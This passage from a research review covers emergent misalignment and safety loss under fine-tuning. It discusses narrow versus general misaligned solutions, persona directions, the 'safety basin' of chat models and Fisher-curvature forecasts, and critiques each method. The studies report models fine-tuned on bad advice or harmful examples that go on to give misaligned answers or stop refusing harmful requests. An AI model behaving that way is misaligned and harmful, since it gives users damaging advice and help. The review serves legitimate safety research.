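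- **Stability.** They replaced each solution $x$ with $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\,x + \epsilon y$, where $y$ is noise perpendicular to $x$. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster in all three forms.
- **Continued training.** When they removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow solutions turned back into general ones.

These results support the claim that training tends to find the general solution, but they don't establish that its geometry is the reason. The narrow solutions came from training with an extra penalty, which, as one commenter noted, normally makes the original loss worse. Other commenters suggested that the narrow rule itself adds to the loss, because a model that gives bad advice only on medical questions has to distinguish them from other questions, and a question about jaw pain might be dental. If this uncertainty lowers the probability of the expected answer to 95%,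 the loss is about 0.05 nats, while a mistake that lowers it to 2% gives a loss of 3.9 nats. A model that always gives bad advice avoids this added loss.

The norm and stability tests also overlap, because the noise grows with the size of the solution, so the narrow solution receives more noise if it is larger. Rescaling is a smaller concern, because it can change the norms of an adapter's two matrices but not the norm of the single vector, which gave the same result. The post reports no test with a second optimiser.

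A small change in the weights can also produce a large change in behaviour. The general solution changed the model's predictions about twice as much as the narrow one, even on medical questions.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues already knew which solutions were generally misaligned when they made these measurements, but one of their observations is closer to a diagnostic. Some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers at first, but gave some when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. Scaling revealed a tendency that ordinary questioning had missed, though the test still needed questions that could bring out the behaviour.

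Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for other solutions by trying 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one narrow dataset. None improved alignment on general questions while keeping training loss similar or lower. This fits the account of a strongly preferred general solution, at least for that model and dataset.

### Steep directions and a forecast from the first step

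If broad basins explained emergent misalignment, the loss might be unusually flat in the directions that produce the misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model with 14 billion weights. Nadaf extracted eight directions from the weight changes in three published misaligned versions of the model, and measured how a loss based on the model's behaviour grew along each direction.

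An ordinary quadratic valley gives an exponent of 2. The measured exponent was 2.001 for the misalignment directions and 2.002 for random directions, and the method correctly returned 4.00 on an artificial quartic valley. The misalignment directions were steeper than the random ones, with 6.92 times the total curvature, which is the opposite of what the broad-basin idea would suggest. This steepness is compatible with the low norm of the general solution, because a short step in a steep direction can change behaviour a great deal.

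Nadaf built those directions from already misaligned models, but also calculated, before training, how far the first Adam step would shift the model's preference from an aligned answer to a misaligned one. Across 75 groups of prompts, these predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shifts, up to 375 training steps later.

However, the forecast mostly identified prompts on which the model's preference moves easily under any training, so a developer couldn't have used it to pick out the more dangerous of two datasets. Ordinary chat data pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did, with average cosines of 0.0233 and 0.0192. For the same code, a harmful framing gave a slightly higher forecast than an educational one, but the models trained on the harmful version gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for the educational version.

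Nadaf found that removing a small set of "persona" directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, though the model then also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients had no effect.

These results come from one model, and emergent misalignment varies with the training setup. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that whether fine-tuning uses a misalignment direction in Qwen2.5-32B depends on the training method. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately.

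### The safety basin of chat models

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) mapped the region of weights in which a chat model keeps refusing harmful requests. They took four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, moved each model's weights in random directions, and measured the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests the model didn't refuse. Safety hardly changed near the original weights, then collapsed abruptly further out. They called the safe region a safety basin.

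To make the distances comparable, they scaled the random direction $d$ in each layer $i$ to the norm of that layer's weights:

$$\hat{d}_i = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}\,\lVert W_i \rVert_F$$

This removes the effect of rescaling whole layers, but not the effects of rescaling single units or of the other symmetries of attention. Peng and colleagues' VISAGE score is the average of 100 minus the attack success rate, over steps $\alpha\hat{d}$ with $\alpha$ between −0.5 and 0.5. As written, the formula leaves out points where every request succeeds. Two models that are perfectly safe inside their basins and completely unsafe outside would therefore both score 100, even if one basin were four times as wide. They describe the score as an average depth and leave width to future work.

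A comparison of two models tested whether the score predicts the effect of fine-tuning on harmful examples. The last three columns give attack success rates on 520 requests.

| Model | VISAGE | 10 harmful examples | 50 harmful examples | 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer, but a single pair of models is very weak evidence. The differences are also small given how noisy safety measurements are. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that every factor it varied affected the safety measurements, often substantially. Peng and colleagues used only one optimiser, AdamW, and didn't test rescaled copies of the models.

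The score depends on both the weights and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Removing the default system prompt lowered Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1's score from 74.11 to 20.78. The shape of the basin also depends on the requests. On prompts that attackers had designed to defeat LLaMA2, some slightly altered versions of the model were much safer than the original.

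Random directions are a poor guide to fine-tuning because, as Peng and colleagues note, fine-tuning moves the weights along a few directions that a random one almost never matches. Training on 100 harmful examples took LLaMA2 out of the basin, but adding 100 safe examples kept it inside, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. *AsFT* (2025) later formally defined the basin, still using random directions.

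### Forecasting loss of safety from curvature

Later work looks at the directions that fine-tuning actually takes. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from the Fisher information matrix $F$, computed on examples of safe behaviour. For a small weight change $\Delta w$, the loss of safe behaviour is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^{\top} F\,\Delta w$$

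They argue that a few steep directions account for most of this loss, and that fine-tuning can drift into them even if its first step avoids them. If $g$ is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and $\nabla g$ its matrix of derivatives, the weights after a short training time $t$ have moved by about

$$-t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

If $g$ has no component in the steep directions, movement along them comes from the second term and grows with $t^2$. The harm depends on the square of that movement, so it grows with $t^4$, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. This holds only early in training and if the second term points towards the steep directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues did not measure that term in their models because doing so would take too much computation, so they haven't shown that the loss of safety is inevitable in practice.

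*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports instead that fine-tuning leaves the part of the loss landscape that governs safety largely undisturbed. Models' responses to safety data before and after fine-tuning had correlations above 0.77, while the correlations for other data were low or even negative. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) sets out a way to track changes to the landscape after they have happened, by comparing the largest Fisher eigenvalue in each block of a model before and after harmless fine-tuning.

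Springer, Lee and colleagues tested a forecast based on an overlap score. To compute the score, they compressed the actual weight change from fine-tuning, $\Delta w$, and the matrix $F$ with a random projection, then calculated $\Delta w^{\top} F\,\Delta w$. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, and a language model rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.24 and LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 1.11.

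| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | LLaMA, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA | Overlap in full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 | low |
| Random general instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 | low |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 | low |
| General instructions with gradients like harmful data | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 | not clearly higher |
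| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 | high |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 | high |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 | high |

After full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the score separated bad advice and openly harmful data from most of the harmless data. It failed to flag the selected general instructions, where a warning would be most useful because the data look harmless. It was also low for school mathematics, which made Qwen nearly as harmful as the financial advice did. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness.

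The score is partly protected against rescaling, because when a whole layer is rescaled, the effects on the weight change and on the gradients cancel. The random projection breaks this cancellation when individual units have different scales. The score also quadruples when the weight change doubles, so it may partly reflect how far fine-tuning moved the weights. The main results do not include a comparison with that distance alone or a test of a second optimiser.

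Springer, Lee and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment, using only the fine-tuning data and a Fisher matrix computed in advance. But the formula also uses the final weight change from fine-tuning, so a developer can compute the score only after fine-tuning the model, when they could test its answers directly.
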